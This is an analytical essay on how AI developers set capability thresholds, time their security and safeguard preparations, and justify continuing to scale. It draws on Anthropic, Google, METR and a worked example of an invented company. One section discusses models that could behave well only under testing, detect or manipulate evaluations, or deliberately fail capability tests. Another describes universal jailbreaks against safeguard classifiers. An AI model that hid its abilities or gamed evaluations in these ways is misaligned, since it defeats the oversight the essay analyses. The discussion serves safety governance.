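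The February Risk Report shows how this happens. On one set of virology tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 0.91, above the 0.8 that Anthropic had set as the level of concern for ASL-3. In a more realistic trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, scored 63%. That is 2.53 times as high, just short of Anthropic's threshold of 2.8. But the 63% had a margin of error of 13 points either way, and 70% would have reached the threshold. Every participant made critical mistakes that would have caused the plan to fail.

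A written plan is still very different from laboratory work. Anthropic said it had supported an "extensive wet-lab trial", in which people handle real biological materials, and that the results were ambiguous too. It did not name the trial, but it was probably the one in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Active Site, which ran that trial, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks related to building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet. The others could also use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Active Site's summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

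Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. Among those who stayed for the full study, 80% of the group with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of the group without it, but this difference may be due to chance because it was one of several comparisons.

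Tests on a computer give a very different impression. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, but made no clear difference in one long virology exercise where everyone received the key scientific paper. The researchers suspected that providing this paper had turned a search for information into a reading task. If so, AI may mainly help novices find what they need, which is valuable but does not teach them laboratory skills such as keeping cells alive.

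Even a clear laboratory result would leave open how much danger it implies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reported that if a future version of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, forecasters would associate that with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That is an informed guess and could easily be wrong by a wide margin. Laboratory trials are also slow. The original trial tested models from mid-2025, and Anthropic complained that more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

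AI research has the same problem. Anthropic had decided that it could no longer rule out the ability of an entry-level researcher if a model scored 0.6 on a set of research tasks, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. Yet none of the 16 staff Anthropic surveyed thought the model could be made into a replacement for such a researcher within three months. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to show this. METR relied partly on evidence that a developer cannot have when deciding whether to release a model, including the lack of public reports since the release that the model had automated any important field of research.

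Tests become even less informative as models become more capable. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. By November, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold for AI research by 15 July (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

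### Precise or broad

A developer could try to avoid such disputes by setting a very precise threshold, such as a score of 0.6 on a named test. Everyone would then know when a model had crossed it, but the score might have little to do with the danger. Opus 4.6 passed that mark without being able to replace a researcher. Missing a real danger is a worse error. METR objected that Anthropic's argument about Opus 4.6 overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. A company that watched only for full automation could therefore miss the start of the danger. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped tying its thresholds to tests named in advance, partly because such tests might miss emerging risks.

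A broad threshold such as "dramatic acceleration" covers more of the danger. But people who agree on all the facts can disagree about whether a model has reached it, and the company developing the model will usually decide, often with a product waiting for release.

It is probably best to use both. The developer describes the dangerous ability in broad terms, so that readers can judge whether the tests are appropriate. It also names specific test results that will make it act even if it doubts that the model has the ability, and it publishes any change to them with reasons. It still needs a rule for unclear results. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy had a good one, under which Anthropic would act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Unclear results then lead to more protection, although the company will sometimes take measures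 that it did not need.

### Larkfield's threshold

Larkfield, the invented developer, could write, "We will strengthen our protections if Heron develops dangerous capabilities," but this promise is too vague for anyone to show that Larkfield had broken it. A better starting point is Larkfield's description of its present measures, where it admits that it cannot stop a state that targets it. This weakness is tolerable only while a state would gain little from stealing Heron.

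> **Threshold.** Our present security is enough only until one of our models can complete most of the research projects that take one of our researchers two weeks. A state that stole such a model could greatly speed up its own AI research, so we need security that meets RAND's SL4 before we have one. **Tests.** Every three months, and before employees start to use a new model, we give our best model 40 projects that we have finished but never published. We first remove the training that makes it refuse requests. Researchers from outside Larkfield choose the projects and grade the results. **Rule.** We will act as though we have reached the threshold if a model completes 10 of the 40 projects, if our models improve in six months as much as they used to in nine, or if we cannot complete the tests. Heron completed 4 projects in November.

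The six-month condition covers a model that cannot finish a project alone but makes the staff much faster. It corresponds to progress at 1.5 times the normal speed, so Larkfield would act well before the doubling in Anthropic's policy. The threshold covers only one kind of harm, so Larkfield would need another for biological weapons, starting from its misuse filters and the 46 employees who can use Heron without them.

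Larkfield would act once a model completes 10 of the 40 projects, although the dangerous ability is completing most of them. The gap is a buffer, and how large it needs to be depends on how long SL4 security takes to build.

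## How to work out when preparation must begin

Larkfield needs SL4 security before one of its models can complete most two-week research projects. To work out when to start building it, the company has to know how far away that threshold is and how long the work will take.

### What "in time" means

A protective measure is ready in time if it works and has passed its tests before the first exposure it is meant to cover. Different measures cover different exposures, so they have different deadlines.

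Security has the earliest deadline, because a thief can take the weights as soon as they exist. That includes unfinished weights, since developers save copies of a model throughout training. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 requirements to any model that was dangerous at any stage of training, and promised to have the security in place before training such a model. It noted that safety training would offer little protection after a theft, because someone could almost certainly undo it for less than 1% of what the model had cost to train.

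Internal controls must work before internal deployment, when employees or other AI systems start to use the model. For an ASL-3 model, Anthropic promised to log all internal use, keep the logs for at least 30 days and monitor them for harmful use or unexpected attempts by the model to act in the real world.

Safeguards against misuse must work before anyone outside the company can use the model. This is often earlier than the public launch, since testers, contractors and selected customers may get access first.

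A developer must have alignment evidence ready before it relies on a model for work where sabotage would matter, such as reviewing code or testing the next model. It can build the tests and practise running them on older models, but it can't complete the evidence until the new model exists, so it has to leave time between the end of training and the model's first use for such work.

A single deadline at public release would come too late for security and internal controls. Suppose a company finishes training a model at the end of March, gives it to employees at the end of April and sells it from August. If security and logging are ready at the end of July, the company meets the release deadline. But by then the weights have been poorly protected for at least four months, and employees have used the model without logs for three. If the company keeps the model for its own research, a release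 deadline would never require these protections.

Some policies set separate deadlines for security and deployment safeguards. Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed it to continue training once ASL-3 security was in place, even if the deployment safeguards were not. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also requires adequate security before further development, but safeguards against misuse only before external release. For models that reach its thresholds for AI research, Google also requires safeguards before "high-risk" internal use, such as automating that research. Google may judge its security adequate if it matches what other companies apply to similar models.

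### Calculating the time left

Suppose effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years it has grown by *g*<sup>*t*</sup>. If the threshold lies a factor *M* ahead, the developer reaches it when *g*<sup>*t*</sup> = *M*, so the time left in years is

> *t* = ln *M* / ln *g*

where ln is the natural logarithm. For example, at 9× a year a threshold that is 3× ahead is half a year away, because two increases of 3× make 9×.

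A measure's lead time runs from the decision to build it until it works and has passed its tests. The developer should also allow a margin for delays and for errors in the forecast:

> latest start = date of first exposure − lead time − margin

Anthropic's original policy shows how little time a buffer can leave. Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning at "slightly lower capability levels than those we are concerned about". It aimed for a buffer of 6× in effective compute and promised to test after every 4× increase. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the warning level at one test and isn't tested again until effective compute has grown 4×, which leaves only 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5× of the buffer.

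At 9× a year, the rate in Anthropic's later example of normal progress, the whole buffer lasts 9.8 months. A 4× increase takes 7.6 months, so the latest possible warning comes 2.2 months before the threshold.

Anthropic also promised to test its models every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. If those tests cover all progress, the warning comes at most three months into the buffer, which leaves at least 6.8 months to prepare.

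| Growth in effective compute | 6× buffer lasts | 4× increase takes | Left after the latest warning, testing every 4× | Left after the latest warning, testing every three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9× a year | 9.8 months | 7.6 months | 2.2 months | 6.8 months |
| 35× a year | 6.0 months | 4.7 months | 1.4 months | 3.0 months |
| 81× a year | 4.9 months | 3.8 months | 1.1 months | 1.9 months |

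The rate of 35× is Anthropic's estimate for 2018 to 2024. Progress is twice as fast at 81× as at 9×, so the first three durations in the table halve. The last column shrinks by more than half because the interval between tests stays at three months.

Few companies could make a major improvement to their security in 2.2 months, but Anthropic designed the buffer so that it could continue training safely while staff ran the tests. It promised to pause if the next level's measures weren't ready. If a model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights and its executives would consider deleting them. The buffer could therefore give the company time to stop training, but not to prepare the next level's measures. Anthropic also promised to forecast each model's capabilities before training it, which could have given more notice, but it described these forecasts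 as information for executives and the board rather than hard commitments.

A commenter on *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* wanted critics to examine whether a 4× interval between tests was too long, since a company might "blow past the intended capability limits". The figures support this worry. Anthropic itself suggested that it might test after every 2× increase at higher safety levels, which would leave at least six months at 9× a year.

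### Why there may be less time than the formula gives

Growth in effective compute is an imperfect guide to when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, because steady progress on each step of a task can look like a sudden jump on the whole task. Suppose each of Larkfield's 40 test projects has 20 steps, and a mistake in any step ruins the project. A model that gets each step right 89% of the time would complete about 4 projects. At 93% it would complete about 9, and at 97% about 22. Both improvements are four percentage points, but the second takes the model from below Larkfield's warning level of 10 projects to beyond the threshold. Real models can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the actual numbers would differ.

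Compute also grows in jumps, because a company trains one large model and then a larger one. If the next model uses ten times the effective compute of the last, a single training run can cross the entire 6× buffer. Anthropic therefore promised to test during training as well as afterwards. It acknowledged that an unfinished model may perform worse than the finished one because it hasn't yet had all its fine-tuning.

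The growth rate may also rise, especially near a threshold for automated AI research, because a model close to that threshold may already be speeding up that research. At a growth rate of 9× a year, a developer might expect to reach the threshold in 9.8 months. If progress doubles in speed after four months, the remaining 5.8 months become 2.9, and the developer reaches the threshold after 6.9 months.

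Planning for the earliest plausible date is therefore safer than planning for the most likely one. Preparing too early wastes some money and staff time, but a developer that prepares too late has to pause or run a risk it promised to avoid.

Lead times are uncertain as well. Christiano expected major improvements in information security and risk evaluation to take a fairly long time. If a measure depends on a scientific advance, as METR thought it might for models that automate AI research, nobody can give a lead time. The developer can start early but cannot calculate a start date that would guarantee success.

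### Why Anthropic gave up its fixed buffer

Anthropic removed the 6× buffer in October 2024 and extended the testing interval from three months to six. According to the changelog in its current policy, it did so because testing every three months had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over more comprehensive ones and better methods. Anthropic also thought the science of evaluation was too immature for confident predictions about "the precise buffer we should require".

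Anthropic replaced the buffer with a requirement to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold unless widely available techniques improved surprisingly fast. It aimed to finish each full assessment within about a month of its due date. Staff also had to forecast informally whether more training or better techniques would raise the test results before the next assessment. If a model was just below a threshold, the executive in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual 4× until ASL-3 measures were in place.

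Anthropic makes a good point about rushed tests, because a poor test can miss the danger however often staff repeat it. But a longer interval between tests leaves less time to prepare. At a growth rate of 9× a year, the latest warning within a 6× buffer would come 3.8 months before the threshold instead of 6.8, and the assessment could take up one of those months.

The argument about precision is weaker, because a developer that sets its buffer too large starts work sooner than necessary, which is usually a tolerable mistake. Without a stated buffer, outsiders can't easily tell whether it started soon enough. However, the original policy let Anthropic replace a test that turned out to leave more than a 6× buffer. To use that rule properly, the company would have needed a measurement that it later said it could not make with confidence.

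The 2024 policy included one useful signal for starting early. Anthropic aimed to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This checkpoint was well below the threshold for automated research.

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it determines that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Neither reporting deadline sets when work on a new protective measure should begin.

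### Early-warning tests

Google runs "early warning evaluations", which should show when a model may reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. For each critical level, Google sets a lower "alert threshold". Once a model reaches that threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response plan, usually with stronger measures. If it decides that the critical level is still distant and the risk acceptable, it may raise the alert threshold instead. It may also test more often if models improve too quickly for the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level to give enough warning.

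Google's cybersecurity tests triggered an alert at least one model version before the critical level. According to a Google model card excerpted on the website ConductAtlas, Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. The next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was more capable and also reached that threshold, but not the critical level. Google continued to apply safeguards.

For AI research, Google looks at its own progress as well as test scores. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but found that some parts of the work were becoming automated, with people still involved. This partial automation is useful early evidence, because a company can see parts of its research speed up before the whole process does.

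The main weakness of Google's system is that an alert may not leave enough time to build the necessary protections. Google sets its alert thresholds only "marginally earlier" than the critical levels, to cover the time until the next assessment. It doesn't base that margin on how long any measure takes to build. It also says it may wait until a model reaches a critical level to decide on specific measures, in which case a measure that takes a year to build would be ready a year late. The only fixed point for a full assessment is before a new model's first external release, which is after the deadline for security has passed. Google also assesses models during development, but at its own discretion.

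Google does some of the preparation without waiting for an alert. Google DeepMind (2025) said it applied safety and security measures before models reached critical levels, as part of its normal development. In April 2026 Google added "tracked capability levels", which call for lighter measures at lower levels of ability. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) has a similar pair of levels, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as intolerable thresholds.

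A warning level can show that the threshold is near, but a developer needs an estimated date to know whether a 14-month project will finish in time. The European Union's code of practice calls for such estimates, and METR's (2025) template for companies includes the heading "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

### Larkfield's timetable

Suppose that on 1 December 2026 Larkfield estimates that its threshold is at 6× Heron's effective compute, and that its effective compute is growing 9× a year. It would then reach the threshold in 9.8 months, around 25 September 2027. It expects to spend 12 months building SL4 security and two months testing it, which is probably optimistic. Logging for everyone who uses the model, including contractors, will take four months. The alignment assessment will take six months, the last of which must be spent on the new model.

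| Measure | Deadline | Lead time | Latest start | Position on 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL4 security | Before the weights reach the threshold, late September 2027 | 14 months | Late July 2026 | 4.2 months late |
| Complete logging | Before internal deployment, late September 2027 | 4 months | Late May 2027 | 5.8 months to spare |
| Alignment assessment | Before employees rely on the model, late October 2027 at the earliest | 6 months | Late April 2027 | 4.8 months to spare |

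These dates include no margin. With a margin of two months, Larkfield would be more than six months late on security.

Postponing the new model's release would not help, because the weights could be stolen before release. Larkfield could pause training before reaching the threshold and wait until the security is ready in February 2028, a delay of about four months. Alternatively, it could slow down throughout the year. If effective compute grew by 4.6× a year instead of 9×, it would take 14 months to grow 6×, and the security would be ready just in time. In 2023 Christiano mentioned that governments might impose a similar limit on growth, partly to reduce the risk of surprises.

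Larkfield could also protect fewer systems at first. It might be able to finish a small, isolated network for the new model's weights before it can secure all its systems. Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed a temporary measure of this kind if it gave the same assurance as the full standard. Larkfield could instead go ahead with inadequate security for four months, but this would break its own policy unless it changed the policy first.

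Larkfield's existing rule would not have prevented this problem. The rule requires the company to act at 10 completed projects, and Heron completed only 4 in November, so no test has triggered a warning even though the security work is already late. With growth of 9× a year, a lead time of 14 months requires a buffer of about 13×. Larkfield needs about 22× because it tests every three months and could find out three months late.

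Larkfield could look for an easier test that would give a warning that early, but it would have to guess how the results relate to the threshold. It would do better to keep the present test and add a rule based on dates:

> Every three months, we will estimate the earliest date on which we could plausibly have a model at the threshold. We will start work at once on any measure that might not be ready by its deadline if we waited for the next estimate.

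## Whether it is acceptable to go ahead on the strength of preparation

Larkfield's managers could read their timetable and still decide to continue. They might argue that Heron is fairly harmless, that they know what the next models will require, and that they have started work on it. Christiano made a careful version of this case in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He thought developers were not ready for very powerful AI, and that in an ideal world the safest course would be to pause immediately until they were. But he judged the risk in 2023 low enough that continuing was "defensible" for a company or country with a sufficiently good plan for detecting and reacting to increasing risk.

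### The argument in full

The argument has five premises:

1. The developer's present models are safe enough under its present measures.
2. Much greater danger will come only from models past the capability threshold.
3. The developer will notice the threshold approaching.
4. The stronger measures can be working by the time a model reaches the threshold.
5. The developer will install them by then, or stop.

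The developer may therefore keep making its models more capable before the stronger measures exist, and may cross the threshold once those measures work.

Good plans for later models don't help if present models are already too dangerous. If a serious danger arises below the threshold, the developer will face it with only its existing measures. A developer will cross the threshold if it gets no warning or ignores one.

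If the premise about time is false and the measures can't be ready, a developer may still do no harm by continuing for now, as long as it keeps its promise to stop before the danger arrives. But safety then depends entirely on that promise, and the developer's preparation can't justify crossing the threshold. Larkfield is in this position, with 14 months of security work to do in 9.8 months.

If the five premises are independent, a developer that is 90% sure of each can be only 59% sure (0.9<sup>5</sup>) that all of them are true, even though it might feel well prepared. To be 90% sure of all five, it would have to be about 98% sure of each. If any premise is false, the argument no longer gives a reason to expect safety, although a catastrophe won't necessarily follow.

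### Dangers below the threshold

A model may become more dangerous after its developer has finished it, because better fine-tuning and tools can add abilities without an expensive new training run. If thieves have already spread its weights, the developer can't add protections to those copies. Karnofsky, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy and married to Anthropic's president, made these points in *We're Not Ready* (2023). He concluded that training models even slightly bigger than the best of 2023 added noticeably to the risk.

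Christiano saw a small but real risk below the level at which Anthropic would require ASL-3 measures. If the choice had been his, he would have lowered that level or required stricter measures for any system bigger than LLaMA, a model Meta had released that year. He accepted the higher level because he wanted a compromise that others would adopt, so "safe enough" was partly a judgement about what was politically possible.

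It was also a judgement about models of GPT-4's generation, and a developer has to make the case again for each new model. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he did not think the catastrophic risk from current systems was high, which is a weaker claim than saying it was low. A developer can also be right about its current model without having shown it, as METR found with Claude Opus 4.6, and the same weak argument might fail for the next model.

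The second premise, that greater danger begins only at the threshold, holds only if the developer has thought of the right dangers. One commenter on Christiano's essay warned that solving every known problem would not be enough for safety, and compared doing so to training a model on its own test questions, after which a good score proves little. Christiano agreed that unknown dangers were a valid concern, but replied that critics could not shift the burden of proof "by fiat". He argued that governments and companies would not take significant action over a danger that nobody could describe. He was probably right about what would persuade them, but this doesn't make the premise more likely to be true.

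Christiano gave a better reply in his interview with Patel. He thought that, for the time being, the ways people could cause great harm with AI would resemble what they could do with weaker AI or other tools, so a developer could work from a list of known threats. The developer could also use a test of general ability as an early warning. Christiano expected a model to pass Anthropic's tests of autonomous work before it could cause most kinds of catastrophe, so the developer would not have to predict which kind.

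But he also expected that AI would eventually make possible "totally different ways of killing a billion people". The list of known threats therefore becomes a less reliable guide each time a developer raises its threshold.

### Whether the developer would notice

Some critics doubt that the warning would come at all. Suppose a developer tests its models for dangerous aims and retrains each one until it passes. A model that passes may have no such aims, or it may have learned to behave well during tests, and the developer can't tell which. Even a model that doesn't intend to deceive might behave well in every test only because no test gives it real power. Anthropic acknowledged part of this problem in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The company expected to keep making a strong argument that its models would not commit serious sabotage, but would not guarantee it, because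 the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

A developer can avoid some of this difficulty by testing a model's capabilities, since it can find out whether a model is able to break into a server without knowing the model's aims. A model could fail such a test on purpose, but only if it was already good at deception, so a developer that starts early and also tests for deceptive skill has a fair chance of getting a warning before a model can do this.

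The way the test is run matters a great deal. In a reply to Christiano that appears in *All of Beth Barnes's Comments + Replies*, Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, wrote that testers should first fine-tune the model on similar tasks, spend about $1,000 on computing per task, and count a task as passed even if the model succeeds only 10% of the time. Assuming tests like these, Barnes broadly shared Christiano's view that Anthropic's original ASL-3 threshold was more than 90% likely to trigger before an irreversible catastrophe, and both of them supported the policy. Even a 95% likelihood would leave a one-in-twenty chance of no warning.

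Testing a model's abilities also addresses only part of the objection. Once a model has passed the threshold, the developer needs evidence about its aims too, and a deceptive model could fake that evidence.

People may also miss a threshold because they don't want to find that a model has reached it. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to pause. Karnofsky reported "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, although he did not think the company had made unreasonable calls. Williams and Freund describe the same incentive. This incentive is most dangerous when test results are ambiguous, as Anthropic's were in biology, because staff can then reach the convenient conclusion in good faith.

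### Whether the measures would be ready and used

In 2023 Karnofsky put the chance of world-transforming AI within a few years at more than 10%. He thought that if it came that soon, having sufficient protective measures ready in time was "not realistic", because better security could take years and alignment needed scientific breakthroughs that might take decades.

By February 2026, Karnofsky had seen Anthropic try to meet such a commitment. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next capability thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the model weights against state attackers by then without pausing or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Staff could either gamble on ambitious projects that would probably waste resources, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement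 would not apply soon.

Karnofsky also described a partial success: Anthropic had made its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. He believed it would not have done so without something very much like its policy, and he thought the effort succeeded because the goal was ambitious but achievable. A developer should therefore ask about each measure separately whether it can be ready. Anthropic could have better filters ready but not security against states, and nobody knows whether alignment measures can be ready.

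Christiano worried more that people would fail to act on a warning than that they would not get one. In the comments on his essay he wrote that managing risks seemed extremely difficult even once they had appeared, and that "almost all of the risk comes from our failure to do so". A promise to stop is also weak if the company can rewrite it, as a commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected and as Anthropic's own rewrite illustrates. Christiano answered such doubts by saying that outsiders need not trust a company's motives. They can judge what it does, push it to do better and build support for government action. The premise then depends on how strong that outside pressure is.

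Anthropic's experience suggests that several premises can fail together. Anthropic could not achieve security against states, so reaching the threshold would have meant a pause. This gave staff a reason to see the threshold as further away and the company a reason to drop its promise to pause. A developer that cannot build a measure in time should therefore also place less trust in its test results and its promise to pause. The earlier figure of 59% is only a rough guide because it assumed that the premises were independent.

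### The dispute over a tenfold reduction

Christiano's guess that very good policies might cut risk tenfold depends on both detection and response. Suppose people detect a share *d* of dangerous situations in time and respond well enough in a share *r* of those. The share of the risk that remains is then

> 1 − *d* × *r*

Christiano explained that his figure reflected the chance of getting good evidence before a catastrophe, assuming very good implementation, which means he took *r* to be close to 100%. He also thought that safety standards would need to identify more than 90% of the cases that really were unsafe. With 90% detection and a perfect response, a tenth of the risk remains.

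| Detected in time | Good enough response | Risk remaining | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 10% | 10× |
| 90% | 80% | 28% | 3.6× |
| 90% | 50% | 55% | 1.8× |
| 90% | 22% | 80% | 1.25× |

The commenter who had found the tenfold claim wild initially guessed a reduction of about 1.15×. Another commenter pointed out that regulation of nuclear power, medicines and workplaces might have reduced harm tenfold or more. The first commenter then raised the guess to 1.25×, which is in the last row of the table.

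Most of the remaining disagreement was about what a pause would achieve. Christiano thought a serious effort to solve alignment could be about a thousand times as large as a weak one. Even if it failed, he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that the world could hold off on AI development for many years. The sceptic first thought there was not much more than a 5% chance that a thousandfold effort would change the outcome, and later raised this to perhaps 20%. The sceptic also doubted that anyone could reliably recognise a safe system, and expected some countries to refuse to join a pause or to leave it.

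The sceptic and Christiano also had different policies in mind. The sceptic took "very good" to mean better than about 95% of the policies one could realistically hope for. Christiano imagined political will closer to what a global moratorium would require, with export controls on countries that did not cooperate.

Neither of them had data, and both were guessing about developers and governments across the whole world. A single company cannot use the tenfold figure to defend its own decision to continue, because it controls only a small part of the response. The figure also leaves out some dangers. Christiano said he didn't think a responsible scaling policy could address other mistakes that humanity might make during very rapid technological change.

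### What is defensible for a company may be unwise for the world

Barnes agreed that it was defensible for an individual company or country to continue, but thought it was "not sensible for the world to be doing this overall". Barnes saw perhaps a one-in-a-thousand chance that better tools and fine-tuning could overcome key limitations of existing AI agents. Because of that chance, Barnes would not have released the weights of current systems or built larger ones if deciding for the whole world.

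A company deciding whether to continue compares that with stopping while its competitors carry on. Suppose ten companies are building similar models, and the risk of a catastrophe is 5%. If one company stops, the risk might fall to 4.9%. Each company can truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve little, although the risk would disappear if all ten stopped. Christiano described this reasoning in his interview with Patel. He thought a developer in this situation should still publish the policy it would follow if everyone behaved responsibly.

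The world can't simply choose to stop developing AI. Christiano thought a pause on large training runs in the West alone would have ambiguous effects, because companies could keep accumulating hardware and then catch up quickly, and development might move to countries with weaker rules. Karnofsky had similar doubts about partial pauses but would have supported a global one.

These are reasons for a company to continue under bad circumstances, but they don't make the circumstances good. One commenter wanted every company that believes a sufficiently good global pause would be safer to say so in its responsible scaling policy. This would take one sentence, and it would make readers less likely to mistake "defensible" for "safe".

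### Three meanings of "we are prepared"

Christiano's condition is that a developer be prepared to raise its protective measures to the higher standard. Whether a developer meets it depends on whether the stricter measures are already running, ready to switch on, or only planned.

Suppose a developer's best model cannot help a novice make a known pathogen, but the developer already runs security and filters designed for a model that can. It has no further measures to put in place, so it meets the condition and may raise the threshold in its policy. It should first test the measures against the harder task, since a filter that lets through one harmful answer in a hundred may be good enough for a weak model but not for a strong one. With the measures already running, the developer may train the stronger model, but it must still run the alignment tests before relying on that model for sensitive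 work.

A developer might build a stricter filter but keep it switched off because it blocks too many legitimate questions about biology. Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's filters shows how much work may remain at that point. Staff had to build the filters into the systems that serve customers, keep those systems running smoothly and cheaply, deal with complaints about wrongly blocked requests, and decide which customers to exempt. They also had to work with partners that offer Anthropic's models on other platforms so that those platforms ran the same filters.

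A developer that has rehearsed all this and knows how long it takes may train the more capable model with the filter still off, as long as it switches the filter on before anyone outside the company gets access. Security for the weights has an earlier deadline and must already be on when training begins.

A plan to build a safeguard is a much weaker reason to go ahead. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic planned "moonshot" research projects to find unconventional ways of protecting its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers. In April 2026 it announced that it had launched the projects and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals. This was progress on the plan, but launching the projects did not make the model weights any harder to steal, and the research may fail. Anthropic also describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments".

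A developer with only a plan isn't yet prepared to handle the more capable model. It may continue below its existing threshold while there is still time to carry out the plan, or if it will stop when time runs out, but it should not raise the threshold. Larkfield's plan for SL4 security therefore has to include the four-month pause.

### What secrecy protects and what it hides

Christiano's minimal policy lets a developer publish its practices and a capability level without revealing which models it has. Suppose a competitor of Larkfield uses the same test of 40 research projects, and its best model completes 9 while Heron completes 4. Both companies can truthfully publish that their models complete fewer than 10, and a thief could not tell from the two policies which company has the better model.

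This protection has limits. If a company raises its threshold only when it has to, thieves can infer from each change that a stronger model is coming. If it regularly lists the abilities its models lack, thieves will also notice when an item disappears from the list. A company can avoid the first problem by raising its measures and threshold long before it needs to, which is another reason to prepare early.

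Secrecy also does nothing against thieves who can judge a company's progress from the products it sells. Christiano wanted stronger security as well as secrecy, because he thought security failures were central to many of the catastrophes one could imagine over the next couple of years.

The same secrecy makes the policy hard to check. A developer that says "Our models are below this level" may have tested its models carefully, passed the level without noticing, or noticed and kept quiet. Outsiders also can't tell whether it strengthened its measures before it had the more capable model or rushed to strengthen them afterwards. They have to take its word that its present models are safe enough and that it would notice the threshold approaching. This undermines one of Christiano's own reasons for wanting published policies, which was to let the public debate whether a developer's measures are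 adequate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy limits this secrecy for some unreleased models. A Risk Report must cover a model used only inside the company if Anthropic determines that it could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. This always includes models that carry out large-scale, fully autonomous research. In other cases Anthropic makes the judgement itself, so it can leave out a model that it considers no riskier than its public ones.

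A developer can also keep its secrets from thieves while sharing them with a reviewer. Anthropic gave METR non-public material for METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and METR then published its criticism of the company's reasoning. A reviewer with enough access could confirm that every model it had seen was below the stated level, without revealing how far below. The public would still have to trust the reviewer, which would have to trust that the developer had shown it every model.

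## Cases in which stronger measures were applied early

A developer can support a claim that it strengthened its measures early by giving four dates: when it promised the measure, when the measure began working, when employees first used the model, and when outsiders first had access. Misuse filters have to work before outsiders get access, logging before employees do, and security before the weights exist. A company can therefore have every measure running at launch and still have introduced logging or security too late.

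### Anthropic's ASL-3 measures, May 2025

Anthropic first promised ASL-3 measures in September 2023. In October 2024 it published a plan for them, which it described as non-binding. The plan had four layers of protection against misuse: rules on who may use a less restricted model, filters that run while the model answers, slower checks afterwards, and quick fixes when someone gets around the other layers.

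After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Anthropic decided to give its next, most advanced model ASL-3 protections even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary, according to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to need only ASL-2 measures, but it had improved on some related tests. Anthropic wanted the stronger protections ready before its policy might require them, and it expected their first version to need a lot of correction.

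That next model was Claude Opus 4. Anthropic announced its ASL-3 measures on 22 May (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). The company had not found that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but it could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3, because Opus 4 did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some weapons-related tests and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before.

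The policy's rule for unclear results therefore required the stronger measures by May. Anthropic had voluntarily started preparing them months earlier. Without that work, it would have had to restrict Opus 4 or delay its release when the tests came out unclear.

Anthropic released a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2 because its improvements were more modest. One critic doubted that the company could rule out the danger for Sonnet 4 either, since the evidence was weak and AI models already did better than expert virologists on some of the best available tests.

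Anthropic said it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further testing cleared the model. Nine months later, it still described the evidence on biological risk as ambiguous. A company that waited for a definite finding would have gone those nine months without stronger measures, which is probably the best argument for applying them early.

### What the filters did in tests

Anthropic assumed that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon, so it focused on universal jailbreaks. These are ways of writing requests that reliably get past a model's safeguards on a whole subject. Anthropic did not aim to block single, widely available facts such as the chemical formula of sarin.

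The main safeguard was Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models that read each request and answer and can block the exchange. Anthropic described prohibited, borderline and clearly harmless uses, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

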